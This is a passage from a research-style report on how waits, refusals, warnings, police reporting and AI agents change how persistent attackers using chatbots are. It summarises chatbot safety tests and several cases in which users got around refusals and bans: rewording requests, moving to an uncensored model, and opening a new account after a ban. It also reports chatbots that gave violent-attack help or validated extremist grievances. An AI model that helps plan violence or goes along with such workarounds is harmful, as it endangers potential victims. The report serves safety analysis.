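Lawmakers wrote the Brady Act's five-day wait to allow time for checking buyers, rather than to let them cool off. According to Luca and colleagues, many states dropped their waiting periods when an instant computerised check replaced the five-day wait in November 1998. Police can also use a waiting period to check whether someone is buying for a person who is not allowed to own a gun, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. In Luca and colleagues' study, the estimated effect of background checks changed with the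 statistical model, so the gun research is better evidence for cooling off than for detection.

A company can also use delay to protect potential victims. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of organisations that secure important software. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that this gave them "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available or reached criminals. Even a patient attacker can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. But the window doesn't help with flaws that nobody finds, or with systems whose owners are slow to install the fix.

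### Waits at AI companies in 2026

AI companies mostly impose waits on people who want fewer restrictions or want to send more requests, and human review causes the longest waits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access for security professionals. The company aims to decide within two days for the lowest level and two weeks for the next, though high demand has slowed those reviews. It sets no target for the highest level, where it works with the US government on each application. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

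OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI reviews each request before enabling access. According to its troubleshooting guide, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Anyone without a suitable key has to buy one, which may add a few days.

These waits are long enough for a brief rage to pass, but they are by-products of the review, and an approved user doesn't wait again. The waits also delay defenders. A security team that finds an intruder in its network can't wait two weeks for better tools, so it has to apply before it needs them. A committed attacker can also apply early, although he would have to pass the checks too.

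An identity check by itself causes little delay. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which takes minutes for someone with a passport at hand. The company uses the check for only "a few use cases". Any deterrent effect probably comes from having to give a real name.

Some companies give accounts more capacity as they get older. Google's customers reach the second paid tier of its Gemini service for developers once they have paid $100 and three days have passed since their first payment. For the third tier, the requirements are $1,000 and 30 days. These waits have become shorter. In July 2025, Google's *Rate limits* page listed a 30-day wait for the second tier. OpenAI used to require a seven-day wait for its second tier, according to a reply in *API account active for two months but still Tier 1*,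 a thread on its developer forum. By November 2026, its tiers depended only on how much a customer had bought.

Moving up a tier lets a customer send more requests but doesn't change which ones the model will answer. The limits are far too high to slow down one person. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists a limit of 5,000 requests a minute for the lowest paid tier, which costs $5 to reach. The attacker in the uplift model's example made 180 requests in 60 days, and could have sent them all in about two seconds at that rate. Rate limits could still hinder someone who runs many agents at once or sends fraudulent messages in bulk.

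The clearest deliberate delay protects account holders. A user who has lost every means of signing in to an account with OpenAI's advanced security must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key, presumably so that the real owner has time to notice a thief. For risky hacking requests, OpenAI says its systems may "block, slow, or reroute" them, but it doesn't say how long a slowed request takes. None of the three companies' published rules includes a cooling-off period that would delay the answer to a worrying question until the next day.

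These rules and guides also give no figures for how much misuse the waits prevent. OpenAI says only that Daybreak's identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but that they meaningfully reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards. Even a measured fall in misuse among Daybreak users would not isolate the effect of waiting, because those users also had to prove their identity and explain their intended use.

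## Refusals, warnings and reporting

A model's refusal can affect an attacker in four ways. It withholds help. It makes the person spend effort on another try, with different words or a different chatbot. It signals that the request is wrong or that somebody may be watching. It can also trigger a review, after which the company may close the account or call the police.

Jailbreak tests measure how well safeguards withhold help and how much effort it takes to get past them. They can't measure the effect of the signal a refusal sends, because professional testers have permission to ask and nothing to fear. They also don't show whether a review would have stopped anyone. These four effects should matter to different people.

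| Effect | Impulsive person | Status-seeker | Committed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds help | Matters if the harm depends on the model | Matters if the help was the quickest way to impress people | Matters only if other sources are worse |
| Costs another try | May be enough to end the attempt | Deters if retrying is dull, attracts if it is a puzzle | Hardly matters |
| Signals wrongdoing or watching | May interrupt the impulse | May frighten or may pose a challenge | Encourages caution more than quitting |
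| Can trigger review | Rarely, since the person makes few requests | More often, especially if the person boasts | Most often, unless the person hides or leaves |

These are predictions based on the motives described earlier. Researchers have run experiments mainly on the signal, mostly with people whose aims were not violent.

Unlike friction, review is more effective against persistent people, because they expose themselves to it more often. Suppose each refused request has a 2% chance of leading an employee to read the conversation. Someone who gives up after three refusals then has about a 6% chance of being reviewed, while someone who makes 50 refused requests has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50). An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home avoids this risk, so review works best on people who are persistent but careless.

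### Warning banners on hacked computers

Criminologists have tested warnings on real intruders. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers solely for people to break into. Once an intruder got in, the computer displayed either a warning or nothing, chosen at random. The banner didn't lock anyone out or add any work, so any difference beyond chance must come from the message itself.

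Maimon and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 86 computers and then with 502, and recorded 1,058 and 3,768 break-ins. The warning banner significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once, and they broke in just as often. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the findings, *David Maimon*, adds that both first and repeated visits were shorter. On repeated visits, the effect was weaker for computers with a lot of bandwidth, perhaps because those are more useful for attacking other people.

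Criminologists call this *restrictive deterrence*, meaning that offenders carry on but limit what they do in order to reduce the risk. A chatbot user who responded the same way would ask fewer questions but still come back. That would hinder a project that needs 200 answers much more than one that needs three. The reason for a shorter visit is also unclear, since an intruder who saw the banner may have felt afraid, suspected a trap or worked faster.

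Later experiments looked at what intruders did once they were inside a system. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, found that a message about surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. Testa and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, examined whether the response depended on the intruder's level of access. They compared intruders who had administrative access, which gives control of the whole machine, with those who had only ordinary user access.

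The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that, overall, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders entered commands to explore the system or change file permissions. It made such commands less likely among intruders without administrative access, but made no difference to those who had it. This fits the idea that a warning works best on people with less to gain, but access is only a rough measure of commitment, since an intruder may have gained full control of a machine through determination, skill or a weak password.

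### Advertisements and pop-up messages

A warning may do more if it arrives before someone has started. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements that appeared when people in Britain looked for denial-of-service attacks to buy. The agency used them for about six months to warn these people that the attacks were illegal.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack data to examine this campaign along with arrests, court sentences and takedowns. While the advertisements ran, the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks on American targets kept rising. In a presentation of the work, Collier and colleagues list advertising among the interventions that worked. According to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and court sentences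 had no widespread effect.

The advertisements probably worked by deterring new customers, because existing subscribers had no reason to search for a subscription. But the police did not choose at random where to advertise, and a comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes, so the result is promising evidence for a cheap measure but not a precise estimate of its effect.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Australia that used a fake website promising free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The participants were 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter the site, unaware that it was an experiment. One group went straight to the landing page. Another saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and another saw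 the same text with an animation.

| Message | Share who tried to enter | Reduction compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | |
| Text | 43% | 28% |
| Text and animation | 38% | 37% |

If the groups were of similar size, chance would rarely produce the gap between the warned and unwarned men, but it could easily produce the gap between the two warnings. The men could get past a warning with almost no effort, so most of its effect must have come from its content. They had also invested almost nothing in the site. Four in ten left even without a warning, and those who left after a warning may have gone to another site.

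The warning therefore turned away roughly a third of the men who would otherwise have gone in, while the banners on hacked computers turned away almost nobody. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that timing explains the difference, but we would expect a message to influence someone who is curious more than someone who has already broken the law and got what he wanted.

A message can also offer help. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, by Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, reports a field experiment on a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Over 140 days and almost 20 million searches, the content of warnings to people looking for child abuse material affected how many sought help. People on Tor have less reason to fear identification, so a warning may not need a credible threat of arrest to have an effect. OpenAI adopted a similar approach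 in November 2026, when its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to support.

### How chatbots answer would-be attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and tried 18 scenarios, as Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes. On average, the chatbots gave actionable help about 75% of the time and discouraged the user in only 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

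At least about half of the answers that withheld help did not discourage the user. The rate of discouragement also varied widely between products. ASIS International reports that Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses and often gave details of a crisis helpline. The other nine chatbots discouraged the user about 5% of the time on average, assuming the overall average counts each chatbot equally. Perplexity helped in every case and Meta AI in 97%.

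OpenAI criticised the study, and Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described its findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. The 75% figure is a poor measure of danger because an answer can be usable without adding much to what a search engine would find. Developers have also replaced many of the models since the test. The low rate of discouragement is harder to dismiss, since a chatbot can easily add a sentence of concern to an answer. But no real attackers took part, so nobody knows how many would have heeded such a warning.

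The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an extremism research group, studied longer conversations. For *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan collected about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots to prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They scored each response from one to five for the risk that it would encourage extremism. One chatbot, Gab.ai's Arya, gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. About one in 30 responses from mainstream products was high-risk.

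In the mainstream products, the average score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Chatbots that began by refusing or redirecting users often drifted into accommodating them, and their responses became no more protective as the prompts moved from grievances towards action. The rise is modest, but it means that the signal tends to weaken for people who keep talking. People who leave after one refusal get the clearest message, although they may need it least. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down.

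OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes work on the same weakness, with updates for spotting risk that builds up over time.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

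The fullest account of OpenAI's decision is a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered banning it and reporting it to the police. They banned it for breaking the company's rules but did not report it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". CIPPIC says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, but OpenAI has never published the conversations.

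The attacker then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. She therefore had to do little more than sign up again to get around the ban. OpenAI also knew less about her after the ban, because it had lost track of someone it had already identified as a concern. A cooling-off period of a few days would probably not have helped either, because more than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting.

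British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's allegation that the review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. The province also argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. Whether it could have depends on what the conversations contained and what the police could lawfully have done about them, and OpenAI has refused to give the province the records. Victims and their families have brought separate claims, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37.

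OpenAI has since changed its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the threat credible and imminent. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have reported the June account under these rules. She dates the work on them to "several months ago", so the company may have relaxed its criteria before the shooting. If it did, reviewing old bans under the new rules might have alerted the police to the account in time.

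The letter promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the whole review process. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small number of serious cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI does not report most banned users to police.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports more changes in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. The pause resembles a cooling-off period, but it follows repeated warning signs rather than the first worrying question. OpenAI will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

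### Beyond closing the account

Dukić and colleagues at ISD argue that a company's responsibility shouldn't end when it refuses a request or bans a user, because the person can take the same grievance to another chatbot. In the most serious cases, they write, closing an account may amount to "harm deferral rather than harm reduction". The Canadian case fits this description, and the attacker didn't have to change chatbots.

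They propose several steps between a ban and a call to the police:

- Companies would write down when staff must escalate a conversation, name the person who decides, and keep a record of how they assessed the risk.
- People with experience in mental health and violence prevention would advise on these decisions.
- Users who pose no imminent threat could get help to calm down or a referral to a support service.
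- The law would define narrowly when a company may or must tell the authorities about an imminent threat.

ISD also wants governments to fund small, supervised trials of chatbots that support prevention workers. These proposals are sensible for the many people whose intentions are uncertain, since a company that can only ban or report will often do too little or too much. Simi and Windisch's interviews with former white supremacists indirectly support the proposals, since something other than technical obstacles had held those people back. But ISD tested what chatbots wrote to researchers, not whether a referral changes what an angry person does, and some people will ignore any offer of help from a company that has just refused them.

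### Reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. Without one, the number can't show whether the new criteria led to more reports. It also doesn't show how many of the people referred would have hurt someone. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

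The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described where he would wait for her and claimed to have bought guns. OpenAI reported this to the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

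His lawyer said he had owned no guns, so he may never have intended to act, and his early arrest makes it impossible to know. The case still shows that reporting a user can lead to the arrest of someone who has already spent time on a plan and whom a refusal might not have stopped. Anthropic also reports users. In October, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after she told Claude about violent ideas.

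Dangerous users are rare, which makes them hard to pick out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. Software that flags 90% of the planners and 0.01% of everybody else would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 harmless people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so human reviewers would have to separate the real cases from harmless users, such as novelists and frightened teenagers.

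The reviewers may not have time to investigate each case. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Companies also ban far more accounts than any such team could investigate individually. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, although that total covers every kind of violation.

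Reporting may also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. Somebody with violent thoughts and no plan might benefit from a calm answer and a helpline number, but may keep quiet if they expect the police to read what they write. A committed attacker who reads about the referrals will avoid the subject or use another model. Those caught through reporting are therefore likely to be people who can't stop talking about their plans. Catching them is still useful, because many attackers reveal their intentions.

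### Sending requests to a weaker model

A company can also pass a risky request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI says it may reroute risky hacking requests.

Rerouting a request to a weaker model withholds only the extra help the stronger model would have given. This could be enough for an attack that only the newest models can assist with, but it achieves nothing if the weaker model can answer the dangerous question too. The main advantage over refusal is that a legitimate user, such as a researcher, still gets an answer when a harmless question sets off the filter. A company can therefore reasonably reroute more borderline requests than it could refuse.

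The effect on attackers depends partly on whether the company tells users about the switch. If it doesn't, a status-seeker has nothing to beat, and nobody gets a hint about which words caused the switch. An attacker may waste days on poor advice without realising that better advice was available. But an impulsive person also misses a warning that might have made him stop. Telling users would restore some of that warning, but committed attackers would also learn that they should try again.

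Secretly switching users to a weaker model can mislead those who mean no harm. A security engineer who asks for a check of her company's software might conclude that it is safe when the weaker model has missed a flaw. Telling users about the switch therefore seems better for professional tools. For a user who seems to be planning violence, a clear refusal with an offer of help looks better than switching models, openly or secretly, because a weaker model may still be good enough to help with a simple attack. These judgements rest on reasoning, since no published experiment appears to have compared refusal with switching models on people who wanted to do harm.

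### When a refusal backfires

Some people may try harder because a model refused them. Young hackers often say they enjoy a challenge, and a refusal gives them one. The warning experiments found no such effect on average, since fewer men entered the Australian website after a warning and the banners did not increase the number of break-ins. The message could still have provoked a few people. Prichard and colleagues counted who tried to enter, so their data can't distinguish a man who ignored the warning from one who would have entered anyway but became more determined after seeing it.

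People may also learn to reword their requests after being refused, as Cisco's tests and the accounts of Boko Haram's trained users suggest. But this doesn't make refusing worse than answering, because a model that answers the first request has already provided the help.

The harm is greater if a workaround learned for one request also works on others, as VPNs did for the Instagram users in China. A model that refuses harmless questions could likewise give thousands of ordinary users a reason to learn and share ways around its safeguards, and an attacker could then copy their methods. No study seems to have measured how often this happens with chatbots, but the possibility is a good reason to keep mistaken refusals rare.

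The wording of a refusal may matter most to people with a grievance. A contemptuous refusal might push someone who already feels humiliated further towards an attack. Shaw and Sellers think an employer's harsh response can have this effect. Their evidence is about employees, so it only weakly supports polite refusals, but politeness has almost no downside.

Bans and refusals can also tip off an attacker. Someone who learns that a company has noticed them may hide better. The Canadian attacker, for example, moved to an account that OpenAI didn't connect to her. By contrast, the Iranian hackers who kept using Gemini after refusals gave themselves away to Google. If the police are already investigating someone, the company may do better to leave the account open and keep refusing the dangerous requests than to ban it at once.

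## How AI assistance changes persistence

People's patience depends partly on how the work is going, and AI affects that. It can get someone past the discouraging first steps, do the tedious work, or encourage the person to carry on. It can also fail so often that the person stops sooner. Models of misuse usually leave out these effects by treating persistence as fixed, as the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues does. This lets a developer reuse one persistence distribution for every new AI system.

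### The first steps

Beginners may be most likely to quit at the start, before their effort has produced any results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes 20 hours, and that people have a 50% chance of quitting in each of the first three hours but only a 5% chance in each later hour. About five of every 100 starters finish. If AI saves two of the first three hours, about 21 finish. If it saves two of the later hours, about six do.

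RAND's hacking trial is consistent with this, since novices gained most on the opening questions, although they were all taking part in a study. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism made a similar point about violent plots when he told DW that finding a manual is different from having a coach. Someone who gets stuck at the start can ask a coach for help but can't ask a manual.

The example probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that people who get through the first hours with AI's help are as patient as those who get through without it. A hard start filters out many people who would have quit later anyway. If AI makes the start easier, some of them will give up in the tenth hour instead of the first.

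### When an agent does the tedious work

An AI agent doesn't get bored, so its persistence can partly replace the user's. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of logs that AI tools had left on the computers of criminals and of people whose intentions were less clear. The logs show what users asked for, what the AI did and how often it went wrong.

| User | What the AI did | What the person still did | Outcome |
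|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service operator with little programming knowledge | Wrote the attack software | Reported faults and argued with the model about further changes | Basic software that worked |
| Experienced bulk-mail sender with weak programming skills | Built and ran the mailing system | Set goals, noticed implausible figures and ordered repairs | A system that sent mail but kept failing |
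| Junior security tester, perhaps without permission for some targets | Ran more than 500 commands | Chose goals and asked for basic explanations | About 1.9 million password guesses in one run, none successful |
| Chinese-speaking user targeting streaming services | Took more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions | Supplied goals, passwords and occasional hints | Access to private camera recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |

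Few people would persist through 1.9 million guesses, but with an agent, the junior tester only had to start the run and ask for changes. The guesses still failed, so an agent's persistence doesn't make up for a method that doesn't work.

The person's remaining work was mostly choosing targets, noticing when something had gone wrong and deciding what to do next. The mail sender sometimes wrote only "u do it". Yet he spent a substantial share of his sessions getting the AI to fix problems its own earlier changes had caused. He knew enough about email to distrust a report that all 2,050 messages had arrived. A beginner might have believed it and carried on with a system that didn't work.

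Cisco Talos concludes that a user's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Beginners could assemble malware that technically worked, but they struggled to improve it, while skilled users built far more effective tools. The denial-of-service operator probably got further than he would have without AI, since he didn't seem to understand the code. He also appeared to control nearly 2,000 television devices already, so even crude software could have done damage.

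The user in the logs who comes closest to being half-committed seems to have hoped to earn bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. This person kept telling the model to use as little computing as possible, asked for serious flaws of every kind at once, and became frustrated when the results disappointed. Cisco Talos has repeatedly seen unskilled users get a model to write and submit such reports, and expects most of the reports to have little value. AI lets these people produce work that looks finished, but the logs contain little evidence that it makes them successful.

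Safeguards rarely stopped the people in this sample, and most got the models to comply without sophisticated methods. One Spanish-speaking criminal spent a lot of time arguing with a model that refused, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. His agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users. But the logs leave out most people who quit after one refusal, and they don't show what any of these users could have done without AI. They are therefore better evidence of how attackers divide the work with an agent than of how many people become attackers because of AI.

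### What Anthropic's cases add

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

The two Chinese undergraduates in that report belonged to a group whose agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, and some of the research continued while the operators were away. Someone who returns to a half-finished project after a month normally has to remember where they were and why they were stuck. An agent with good notes removes most of that work, so an attempt that looks abandoned may only have paused.

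Agents also handled setbacks for attackers. A Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products had detected its malicious software and rework it when they had. Attackers used to spend days on these tedious repairs. This group worked for a state and would probably have made them anyway, but the same automation could keep a less committed group going. Another attacker went after roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

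The attacker closest to a lone amateur is the French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. In a month-long campaign, the activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic says AI can turn such low-level activists into serious threats, but it also describes the campaign as well motivated. AI seems to have made up for the activist's lack of colleagues and skills, not for a lack of commitment.

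Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which seems to contradict the Cisco finding that skill largely decides the outcome. They differ partly because Anthropic picked its most notable cases, whereas the Cisco logs include plenty of mediocre work. The logs are therefore probably the better guide for ordinary users. Both claims can also be true, because a beginner with agents may now do what once took a professional, while a professional with agents does even more.

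In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic suggests that how well someone organises AI agents (orchestration) now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Organising agents takes some patience, but much less than doing every step by hand.

Agents also cost money to run, so an attacker's budget may matter more as agents reduce the need for patience. The would-be bounty hunter was trying to save on computing costs, and the French-speaking activist avoided them by using stolen access to AI services. The uplift model measures persistence in hours, and a version for agents would also need to include money.

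### Encouragement

AI could also change how long a person wants to continue. In the earlier worked example, casual attackers last five hours on average, and about 14% of them finish a 10-hour task. If a chatbot's encouragement doubled their average persistence to ten hours, 37% would finish. Adding five hours of friction would then stop 39% of those who would otherwise finish, instead of 63%. Encouragement would therefore increase the number of casual attackers who finish and weaken friction, one of the safeguards that works best on them. Even with encouragement, almost none of them would finish a 200-hour task.

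Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online extremism, told DW that chatbots can speed up a person's path to violence by validating grievances, even before any planning begins. She added that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists.

Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, compares chatbots to "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers abroad over social media and tried to motivate them to attack. He told DW that lone attackers have to some extent moved to tools such as ChatGPT for this support, but he doesn't think AI has replaced the human planners.

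Comparing a chatbot to a human planner seems right for advice and reassurance, which a chatbot can give at any hour, but the comparison is weaker for persistence. A human planner wanted the attack to happen and could pursue a recruit who had stopped replying. A general-purpose chatbot usually responds only when the user writes, so someone whose interest fades can stop using it.

### The Elevate benchmark

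Most safety tests check whether a chatbot will help with an attack. Elevate, a benchmark built by the Christchurch Call Foundation, tests what happens earlier, while a person's motivation is still forming. The foundation grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed the foundation's Mackenzie Rice, whose team used Elevate to test eleven chatbots.

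In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe a method in which the developers write opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, based on public evidence about extremists. An AI system then plays that person in a multi-turn conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation. A panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks whether the scenarios are realistic.

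Elevate has two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios the simulated user mainly looks for information, and the chatbot should recognise when to decline or hold something back. In "expression" scenarios the user voices a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid inflaming it. Expression scenarios are more relevant to persistence, because a chatbot can strengthen someone's resolve without giving any practical help.

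A chatbot fails a scenario when most of the judges fail that conversation. Rice told Jankowicz that the team did not require unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harm this far from an actual attack. The judges disagreed, as did the governments, companies and campaigners the foundation consulted on the criteria. A majority rule is a sensible response, but it counts a narrow failure the same as a unanimous one, so a chatbot's score depends partly on who the judges are.

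The benchmark also can't show whether anyone becomes more determined. Its simulated users have no jobs or friends, and they don't reconsider their plans. When a chatbot fails a scenario, judges think its response could inflame a real person. That is a reason to fix the chatbot, but it doesn't measure added persistence.

### How often chatbots encourage people

Other tests suggest that encouragement varies greatly between products. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots in their study, and IBTimes UK reports that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. If each chatbot gave a similar number of responses, that is about a tenth of Character.AI's answers.

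*Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* summarises the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of ten chatbots. The study distinguishes validation from escalation. A chatbot validates when it accepts the user's worldview without challenge, and escalates when it adds hostility, expands a conspiracy theory or encourages action. Companion chatbots were generally more likely to validate. A chatbot can also tell someone not to be violent without challenging the conspiracy theory that makes violence seem reasonable.

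*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation when asked to. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Google has since released newer models. The test measures compliance with the kind of request a recruiter might make, so it is weaker evidence of whether a chatbot would urge on a lonely user without being asked.

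Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the ordinary chat product and some through the developer interface, which most automated tests use. The two routes gave very different results. In the chat product, ChatGPT-5 flattered users less and escalated less than ChatGPT-4o. Tests through the developer interface may therefore misjudge what an angry person using the chat product would read, and results for one model may not hold for its successor.

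### Failure and disappointment

Poor advice can make people give up sooner, at least if they aren't paid to stay as Active Site's disappointed participants were. In the worked example, if repeated failure halved casual attackers' average persistence to 2.5 hours, about 2% of them would finish the 10-hour task, down from 14%.

The Cisco logs show both frustration and persistence. The mail sender kept going even though his messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period and Gmail began limiting them. He was running a business, and the AI made most of the fixes.

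Whether AI increases or reduces persistence probably depends on the task. Software usually fails quickly and visibly, and an agent can try again within seconds. A failed laboratory step may set a beginner back several days and leave them with no idea what went wrong. We therefore expect AI to keep more people going in hacking than in laboratory work.

### From more attackers to more risk

Someone who would never have started without AI adds to the number of attackers, which the uplift model holds fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lets it change. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, the expected annual harm is the number of actors, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance of success, times the damage from a success. *Volume uplift* covers the first two factors:

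volume uplift = (actors with AI × attempts per actor with AI) / (actors without AI × attempts per actor without AI)

Suppose 200 groups make 10 attempts each per year without AI, and 250 groups make 12 each with it. The total rises from 2,000 attempts to 3,000, a volume uplift of 1.5. If the chance of success per attempt and the damage per success stay the same, expected harm also rises by half.

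Results vary widely by scenario, both for the best AI of late 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

| Scenario | Assumed attacker | Estimated change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | One of the two largest increases in volume |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | The other of the two largest increases |
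| Ransomware against small companies | About ten people with about $1 million | More attackers |
| Ransomware against large companies | About ten people with about $1 million | Few extra attackers |
| Sabotage of electricity networks | A leading state-level organisation | Attackers on large networks increase more than attackers on small ones |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A state's top hacking unit | Lower volume with the AI of late 2025 |

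The two largest increases involve the attackers with the fewest resources, where we would expect many low-persistence actors. The fall in espionage is less convincing. The estimators thought AI might mislead or slow down elite hackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures had, which by itself lowered the average.

Nine human experts made these estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five invented experts. When both groups assessed the same scenario, their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. This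 may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while quantities such as the number of attackers have no such limit.

The human experts disagreed for substantive reasons. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical, since one gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others expected newcomers to work alone, especially where law enforcement is weak, but critics replied that victims take threats seriously only from gangs with a reputation. The experts also disagreed about whether existing gangs would attack more often, because AI saves time but extra attacks attract attention. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and that caution seems especially justified for its estimates of attack volume.

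A higher volume also doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. Suppose AI adds 95 casual starters to the 100 people in the worked example. If each person makes one attempt, volume uplift is 1.95. The number who finish the 10-hour task rises about 72%, from 17.8 to 30.6. The number who finish the 200-hour task stays at 3.4, because none of the newcomers last that long. Multiplying the old chance of success by the new volume would nearly double the estimated harm from the long task, although the true increase would be zero. A risk model that adds newcomers therefore has to lower the average chance of success to match.

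Failed attempts can still do harm. Companies that pay bug bounties have to read the weak reports that unskilled users write with AI, which leaves less time for real flaws.

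## Measuring persistence in future uplift studies

A developer who wants to account for attackers quitting needs to know how many give up and when. Anyone who designs a safety test already makes assumptions about this when they set the test's length and its rules for retrying.

### The persistence each test assumes

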